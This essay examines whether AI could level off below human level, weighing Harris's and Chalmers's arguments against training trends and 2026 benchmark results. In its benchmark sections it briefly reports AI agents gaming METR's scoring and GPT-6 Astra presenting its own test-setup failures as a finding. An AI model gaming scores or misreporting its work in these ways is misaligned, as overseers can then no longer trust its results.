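# Could AI stop short of human level without a catastrophe?

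## The argument that superhuman AI must come unless civilisation collapses

Some writers argue that superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) must arrive sooner or later, because only a physical barrier that keeps machines from thinking or a disaster that ends civilisation could prevent it. Human-level AI would be able to do nearly all the work that people do, at least as well as a competent person. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, would do it better than anyone. AI systems already outdo the best humans in parts of mathematics and programming, but they still trail ordinary people at other work. Researchers disagree about when human-level or superhuman AI will arrive.

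This is an exhaustive-scenario argument. Someone making this kind of argument lists all the supposed alternatives to an outcome, rules each one out or calls it a disaster, and concludes that the outcome must come. The argument fails if the list misses even one alternative. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have defended guarded versions, but the plainest one comes from a talk.

### Harris's premises and his two doors

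The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave the talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, to a TED audience in 2016, and TED published an edited text of it as *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (2016). Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, or that it is inevitable, must find something wrong with one of three assumptions, Harris told the audience. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, numbered them:

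1. Intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand on the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris supports the claim about information processing by pointing to machines that already beat people at narrow tasks, and to the brain. Harris (2015), in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, had described the brain as "1,200 cc of salty porridge" that nevertheless learns new concepts and uses them in unfamiliar settings. If one lump of matter can do this, a suitable computer should be able to do it too. The brain is good proof that general intelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't show how difficult or expensive it will be for engineers to build.

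Harris supports the claim about the peak partly by picturing intelligence as a line, with a chicken near one end, ordinary people further along and the mathematician John von Neumann beyond them. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the line continues far past von Neumann. He adds that speed alone would put a machine that far along, because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones. A machine no cleverer than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would then do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, since a million weeks is roughly 19,000 years. But Harris assumes that thought speeds up in proportion to the circuits, and a machine may need far more operations than a brain to reach the same idea.

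The argument depends mostly on the assumption that people will keep improving their machines, which Harris defends with the two doors. Behind door one, computer hardware and software permanently stop getting better. Harris suggests that a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause this. He reasons that intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will go on improving them if they can, so anything that stopped people for good would have to destroy civilisation as we know it. Behind door two, the improvement continues year after year until machines are smarter than people and start to improve themselves. Harris finds this door frightening as well, because a slight difference between the goals of such machines and human goals could be enough to destroy us. Neither door includes a world in which civilisation carries on and machines stay less capable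 than people.

The idea of machines that improve themselves goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, in a passage Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

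### Why the argument persuades

Good's deadline passed, but Harris's version of the argument cannot fail in that way because it contains no date. He told the audience that the rate of progress does not matter, since "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". His argument does not need Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue. When AI researchers reply that superintelligence is probably 50 or 100 years off, he calls the reply a "total non sequitur", because superintelligence would still arrive and nobody knows how long it will take to make it safe. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an alien civilisation sends word that it will land in 50 years, and people would not dismiss the message because the date was distant.

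Harris is right that a distant date for superhuman AI would not refute his argument. But because the argument sets no date, no number of years without superhuman AI would count against it, so its support has to come entirely from its premises.

In a later podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, Harris cut the premises to two: that intelligence does not have to be "made of meat", and that people will keep making progress. He also gave a fuller argument for continued progress. He argued that every increment of intelligence is worth having, and that even three per cent more "pays for itself", so developers would never want to stop. This is the strongest part of the case, but it is an economic claim that holds only while the extra intelligence earns more than it costs, and Harris does not discuss the cost.

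It also doesn't follow that "any progress" will take AI to the end zone. Suppose that AI gains ten points on some scale of ability in one year, and that each later year's gain is half the one before. AI then improves every year for ever, but its total gain never reaches twenty points. If human level is twenty-five points above the start, AI never gets there. Harris's conclusion follows only if the gains don't shrink too fast, so the rate of progress does matter.

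We can grant that machines can in principle think as well as people, and assume that no war, plague or asteroid intervenes. The remaining question is whether AI must then reach human level across the whole range of human work, or whether it could level off below that point for decades or permanently, because its developers run short of something they need or because someone withholds it. The length of the halt matters for judging Harris's argument, which concerns a permanent end to progress. A thirty-year halt followed by success would leave his conclusion intact, however much it affected the people who lived through it.

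### How developers make an AI model

The resources AI developers could run short of depend on how they build their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them, without anyone writing rules for the network to follow.

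The first long stage is pretraining. Developers collect an immense amount of material from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. For a language model, most of this material is text. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program then takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the piece that really came next, and computes the loss, −log *p*. If the network gave that piece a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gave it a tenth, the loss is 2.30. Averaged over a great deal of text, the loss measures how well the model predicts. Knowing some chemistry helps a model predict the next line of a chemistry textbook, so training it to predict many kinds of text gives it broad knowledge. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

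In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attributes most of what current AI can do to pretraining. He describes the many other techniques in use as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. He also published the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a line with one bend to the figures. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This acceleration counts against the view that AI will level off soon, but because the test material is one company's code, the figures bear more directly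 on programming than on work such as nursing or management.

In post-training, which comes next, developers may train the model further on selected examples of good work in some field. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human judges. If the task is verifiable, meaning that a computer or a person can check the result quickly and easily, the score can come from the check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Developers have used this kind of training to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better with more computing power for those steps. Bengio and colleagues found that most of the evidence for the benefits of reasoning techniques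 came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about how far the gains would extend to other work.

### What progress depends on

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the input that researchers track most closely. More compute allows a larger network to learn from more data, and larger networks trained on more data have made better predictions and done better on a wide range of tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of about five a year, and training datasets by a factor of about two and a half.

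Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. Researchers multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get effective compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

The efficiency figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter article from a research institute that collects data on AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. The published estimates it gathers range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Much of the gain may also come from better data. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

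Some algorithmic gains grow with the amount of compute used. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. These runs are tiny by present standards, so it is very uncertain whether the pattern extends to the largest models. If it does, a halt in the growth of compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

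Researchers are an input because they devise the algorithms, select the data and design the practice tasks. They also need compute to test ideas, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on research and development. All of this takes money. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a single leading training run at around $500 million when they wrote, and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the institute's findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

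On each path to a plateau, one of these inputs stops growing or someone withholds it. Developers could use up the good training data. Power stations and chip factories could fall behind demand, and investors could lose patience if revenue did not keep pace with spending. New ideas could become harder to find, and AI might not speed up the search enough to compensate. Governments could restrict the training of large models or the building of data centres. The main developers or states could also agree to stop, leaving unused the chips and money that might have gone into a more capable model.

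Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would slow or plateau before 2030, for example because of bottlenecks in data or energy, but also that it would continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They found little agreement among experts about which to expect. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and so from before OpenAI's pretraining accelerated.

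## What it means to stop below human level

Whether AI could stop below human level depends on which kinds of work count, and people who argue about it often mix up four thresholds.

| Threshold | Had AI passed it by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Beating people at some tasks | Yes, long ago |
| Beating people at most cognitive tasks | Arguably yes for short tasks with clear instructions, but not for long and messy ones |
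| Doing all remote work, meaning any job that a person can do through a computer | No |
| Doing all work, including physical work | No |

Human level is just below the last threshold, because it requires AI to do nearly all work rather than all of it. AI could be at human level even if there were a handful of jobs it couldn't do, but an AI that could do every desk job and couldn't cook, nurse or mend a pipe would still be below it. No single person meets this standard, because AI has to match a different competent person in each line of work.

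Other writers define human level differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has created nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, reasoning, social interaction and physical skill. It suggests that level 5 on all nine could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. This definition leaves out physical work.

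Some people think that AGI is already here, or nearly here. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was saying so. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" is a common word for AI's mixture of great strengths and surprising weaknesses.

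### Where AI has overtaken people

The clearest results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after working on it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems by September.

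Some of these results needed ideas that mathematicians had missed. In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes how an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so few were trying to disprove it. The model listed possible ways to disprove it and tried them until one worked, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

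The hardest standard mathematics tests no longer distinguish between the best models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article forecast that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the index. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress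 continued at a constant rate on the fourth measure, a test that allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

The index can't tell us how far AI is from human level, because no point on it stands for a person. Epoch's method is easiest to see in the companion index that it built for mathematics alone. It assumes that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

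σ(*a<sub>j</sub>*(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*)),

where *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the question's difficulty, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Epoch then fixed the scale by placing two models on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match the main index. The step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is therefore larger than the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but both are distances between machines.

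A single score also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used earlier estimates that put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, and found that it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. A computer can check the answers in both subjects, and Epoch warns that work without such checks may not have sped up in the same way.

### How long a task AI can finish

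METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with people. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them. It then runs each AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own) six times on every task, and fits a curve to the chance of success against the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a one in two chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

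As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours puts the best models' horizon at over 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability and about three hours at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

These figures are rough. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the best models may be well beyond that. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the test has only about 230 tasks and very wide margins of error. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, for instance because the agent had gamed the scoring.

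The gap between 16 hours and three hours matters because many employers need far more than 80 per cent reliability. Suppose that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/16)<sup>*β*</sup>), with *t* in hours. This gives 50 per cent at 16 hours and, if *β* is about 0.83, 80 per cent at three hours. The same curve reaches 99 per cent at just under four minutes. That figure is only an illustration, because METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon; measuring one would take many more very short tasks. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow about as fast as those at lower reliability.

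A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that AI can do two days of an employee's work. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new recruit or a freelancer. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, or less than two hours for a 16-hour task. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

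### Results on long and messy work

AI does very well on short, clear office tasks. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers computer-based tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years of experience. When it came out in September 2025, the best models beat the human professionals about 40 per cent of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. Those graders were AI models, and people might have been harsher. Still, this is the best evidence that AI has passed the threshold of most cognitive tasks, provided that someone else has divided the work into tasks.

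Whole projects are much harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compared the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and judged Fable 5's work at least as good on 15.8 per cent of the projects. That is more than six times the 2.5 per cent that the best agent managed when the index came out, but an AI that fails five projects in six is nowhere near doing all remote work.

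In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that now lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the employee standard.

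AI agents have trouble with long tasks even when the results are easy to check. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, had agents carry out office procedures across several business systems and marked them only on whether the databases ended up correct. Claude Fable 5 came first with 51 per cent. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the simulated nine-hour workdays in the ORGWorld test, and that 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent. If each day were independent of the last, a model with Fable 5.2's success rate would complete a five-day week without a failure about 16 per cent of the time. Wiblin reports that Fable 5 completed everything in a task about 3 per cent of the time on AA-Briefcase, which sets a month's work in fields such as product management.

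### Why an uneven profile is hard to sum up

AI is better at some tasks than others, so whether and when it reaches human level depends on how we combine its strengths and weaknesses. It may be well above most people by average test score, but it is far below them by the share of freelance projects it can finish.

An AI's weaknesses usually matter more than its average ability suggests, because most jobs combine several kinds of work. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so output rises by a factor of about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, output would only double. An AI could be superhuman at half the work in every job and still be unable to do any job alone.

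The same arithmetic means the remaining gap can close suddenly. Booking a hotel might take 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, but one that gets each right 99 per cent of the time will do so about 82 per cent of the time. A model can therefore look useless at a job shortly before it becomes good at it, so today's poor results on long tasks are weak evidence that AI will stop improving at that level.

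### Three hard cases

Today's AI is close to one that can prove theorems but cannot run a shop. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and Wiblin describes their performance up to July 2026. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered enough food. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. The shop's AI manager gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

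Losing money doesn't by itself put these managers below human level, since most new cafés run by people also fail. A better comparison is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The best models finish with about $10,000, and the test's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. An AI that is this much worse than people at running a business is below human level, however many theorems it proves, because running businesses is a large part of the work people do. It might still transform science or speed up the search for better AI, so "below human level" doesn't mean "harmless" or "unimportant".

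An AI that can do everything a competent person can has reached human level even if it costs more than the person's wages, because human level concerns ability. Cost already limits the use of the best models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of standard tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the model already isn't worth paying for on many tasks. OpenAI's models wrote more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous mathematical questions that also includes the Riemann hypothesis. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, that much output would cost $4 million, which is a low price for a famous theorem but far too much for an everyday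 task.

High costs have usually been temporary. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, an AI that cost ten times a worker's wage would cost the same as the worker in about two years, even if wages and the price of compute didn't change. Cost would hold AI back for decades only if these savings stopped or the starting price were enormous.

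The remaining case is an AI that can do the work but is illegal to use. In 2026 a US government directive took Claude Fable 5 out of general availability, which Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy, called the first reported case of its kind. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the model was back by 2 July with new safeguards and limited access. Fable 5 was no less capable while it was unavailable. Likewise, a ban on using a human-level AI would leave the AI in existence, and its owner might use it in secret or a thief might copy it. A ban on training stronger models could instead keep anyone from building a human-level AI.

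### Plateau, delay and slow adoption

In a plateau, AI stays below human level for decades or longer. Slow adoption can look the same from outside, because in both cases most people keep their jobs and the economy changes little. We can tell them apart by looking at users who want AI to succeed and have no rule against using it. At Epoch, limited ability held AI back more than habit did. Staff were trying to hand over their work, but the models' output wasn't good enough. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, Epoch removed that task from its test and partly automated it.

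Conversely, if AI stopped improving tomorrow, businesses would still need years to find uses for existing models, so AI companies' sales could keep growing. Rising revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but not that it is still getting better.

A delay is a slowdown or halt after which AI still reaches human level within years or a few decades. 80,000 Hours expects that, if the growth of compute and of the research workforce both slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. If human level is six years away at the present pace, that slowdown would put it 15 to 21 years away. This would matter a great deal to anyone planning a career or a safety programme, but AI would still reach human level. A 30-year halt would count as a plateau, and also as a delay if AI then reached human level.

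Only a permanent plateau would refute Harris, and nobody could confirm one by waiting, since progress might resume the following year. Anyone arguing for one has to explain why the missing ability or resource would stay out of reach, or why people would keep withholding it forever.

### Which plateau claims are still open

AI has not levelled off so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index reached a new high in November 2026, and results are also improving on messy work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixfold, and the money made in Vending-Bench 2 rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. AI's mathematical proofs also show that it can at least match the best people at some work that demands original thought.

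AI could still level off below competent people at long, messy work. 80,000 Hours considers this the strongest case against rapid progress. In this scenario, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks, but developers can't train it the same way on work whose results are slow or difficult to judge. It would then remain a tool, and people would still do the rest of each job. AI could also fall short at physical work, since robotics lags behind. An AI confined to computers would be below human level even if it mastered every office job.

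Much depends on whether AI is catching up on messy work or falling further behind. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of messy work were a thousand times shorter than the horizon for software, and both doubled every four months, the messy work would reach today's software level after ten doublings, a delay of a little over three years. If progress on messy work were much slower, or stopped when compute stopped growing, the gap could last for decades. Wiblin points out that no existing test can settle this, because the two kinds of work are so different that nobody has a common scale for comparing their rates of improvement.

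## Whether the list of alternatives is complete

Harris says that either a catastrophe ends progress or machines overtake people. At least two other futures are logically possible. AI could improve every year forever without reaching human level, or people could keep improving their other technology and never build human-level AI. Civilisation survives in both, so Harris needs a reason to think that neither would last.

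### Improvement that never reaches human level

Whether AI ever reaches human level depends on how fast its gains shrink. Suppose that AI scores 50 on a scale where a competent person scores 100. It gains 8 points in the first year, and each later gain is 80 per cent of the last. After *n* years its score is

50 + 8(1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8<sup>*n*−1</sup>) = 50 + 40(1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>).

Since 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the score approaches 90 and never gets there.

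A slightly gentler decline is enough to change the outcome:

| Year | Score if each gain is 80% of the last | Score if each gain is 85% of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 5 | 76.9 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 85.7 | 92.8 |
| 20 | 89.5 | 101.3 |
| Limit | 90 | 103.3 |

AI passes human level in year 18 at 85 per cent and never does at 80 per cent, but after three years the two scores are only about a point apart. Early in a slowdown, it would therefore be very hard to tell whether AI would reach human level late or stop short of it permanently.

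Nobody knows what one point of intelligence is, but the AI in the example stays below the person on any scale that keeps scores in the same order and gives the person a score. If *f* converts old scores to new ones, every score *s* that the AI ever gets is below 90, so *f*(*s*) < *f*(90) < *f*(100).

However, a new scale can make the AI's progress look much better. Suppose we score the AI by how many times its distance from 90 has shrunk by a fifth. It now gains exactly one point every year, without limit. The old score of 100 has no equivalent on this scale, so we can't tell from the steady climb whether AI will catch up with people. The same caution applies to the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also has no score for a person.

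Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the case for superintelligence more carefully than Harris did. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

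He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to all three. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to build more intelligent systems.

Chalmers saw that shrinking gains could block the last step. If a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation of machines, 2.5 per cent in the one after that, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. He therefore relies on a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

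McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, *δ*, so the increases can't converge. But he must then show that every generation can improve by that much. He accepts that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has since argued that the case for a singularity rests on growth assumptions with too little support.

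### Other routes to human level

The proportionality thesis matters most once machines are more intelligent than people. To show that AI can reach human level, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce the person's behavior. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would have human-level intelligence.

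Emulating a human would avoid the 90-point ceiling. The ceiling applies to one line of improvement, such as training larger and larger neural networks, but an emulation would start at about human level because it copies a human. Chalmers also points out that designers can notice a promising design that is very different from the current one and jump to it, instead of improving a system by small steps. He calls this "hill-leaping".

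Brain emulation is a good reason to doubt that a technical ceiling would be permanent, but it could take centuries. In his reply, Chalmers guesses that scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and one more for the body and its surroundings. That would put emulation at around 2300. If every other method stalled, AI could stay below human level for more than 250 years.

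Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. But the evolution of intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck. However rare that luck was, any intelligent observers would have evolved on planets that had it, so our existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Because of doubts like this, Chalmers later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

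### A fuller list of obstacles

Chalmers sorts the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

Structural obstacles limit what designers can achieve. Human intelligence might be close to the highest level any system can reach, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Returns might also diminish, which he considers the most serious structural obstacle.

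A correlation obstacle arises when the ability that improves itself doesn't bring other important abilities with it. His example fits the AI of 2026 well: programming ability might rise sharply while the ability to solve social problems or make peace stays the same. He replies that an excellent designer can build a system with an ability the designer lacks. An AI that can't run a shop might still write the program for one that can. This is a reasonable reply, but the designer would still need a way to check whether the new system runs a shop well, and checking is the usual difficulty with messy work.

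Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, keep people or machines from using their capacity to build more intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that anyone who can do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A defeater must therefore be either situational, meaning that the circumstances are bad, or motivational, meaning that the will is missing. Disasters and resource shortages are situational defeaters, while disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means are motivational ones.

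"Defeater" has to be defined narrowly. If it covered anything that could prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which could be said of any event.

Harris's first door contains only disasters. Most of the ways in which AI could level off fall elsewhere in the scheme:

| Path to a plateau | Place in Chalmers's scheme |
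|---|---|
| Developers use up the good training data | Situational defeater: shortage |
| Electricity or chips fall behind demand | Situational defeater: shortage |
| Investment stops paying for itself | Situational if the money has run out, motivational if investors have it and won't spend it |
| Research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up | Structural obstacle: diminishing returns |
| AI masters verifiable tasks but not messy work | Correlation obstacle |
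| Governments restrict training or data centres | Motivational defeater: active prevention |
| The main developers or states agree to stop | Motivational defeater: disinclination among those who agree, active prevention for everyone else |

The boundaries are not sharp, and Chalmers acknowledges that resource limits can be either situational or structural. A shortage of data is a situational defeater if developers could collect more at some expense, but a structural obstacle if nobody could ever collect enough, because then they never had the capacity to build the AI.

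He thought that manifestation obstacles were the most serious, and that the most likely defeaters were motivational. He was less worried about resources. He observed that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but thought the foreseeable supply should be enough for many generations of machines more intelligent than people, and that those machines would probably find more. But developers who run short before they have built such a machine can't rely on it to find more.

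Chalmers called active prevention "entirely possible" but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

### Leaving one technology alone

People can hold back from one technology without giving up the rest. Harris's first door requires computer hardware and software to stop improving for good, but chips could get faster, and software for banks, hospitals and films could get better, even if nobody trained a more capable general AI model. Airlines, for example, flew passengers faster than sound in Concorde from 1976 to 2003 and then stopped, largely because of the cost, while ordinary airliners kept improving. Companies have since tried to bring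 supersonic travel back, so a technology that people abandon may not stay abandoned.

Some people in the AI industry think that such choices make no difference in the long run. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argued this in a blog post, "The future of AI is already written". It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley: people can delay reaching the bottom but not avoid it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this total determinism and replies that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. *Water Above the Ocean*, another reply, defends a milder determinism, in which the way a society produces things largely predicts what the society is like.

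A strong tendency of that kind would still allow exceptions, and human-level AI might be one. But Drago's reply doesn't show that AI would plateau either, because people could develop other technologies first and still develop human-level AI later.

### Why a plateau might end anyway

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) gives the best general argument that neglected technologies eventually arrive. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He doesn't claim that they will use those capabilities.

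The conjecture doesn't depend on strong demand for each technology. Research on other subjects produces better instruments and better understanding, until the neglected technology takes very little effort to develop. AI could follow this pattern quickly. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling tenfold every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $100,000 in ten years, even if chips got no cheaper. A ban that relied on inspecting a few giant data centres would by then have little effect. The saving would be smaller if the ban also stopped research on algorithms, because much of the saving comes from that research.

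Bostrom calls this a conjecture because it could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even while continuing other research. The first possibility is close to the ceiling of 90 points, and the second to the decision to leave one technology alone. Anyone who uses the conjecture to argue against a plateau therefore needs a separate reason to rule them out.

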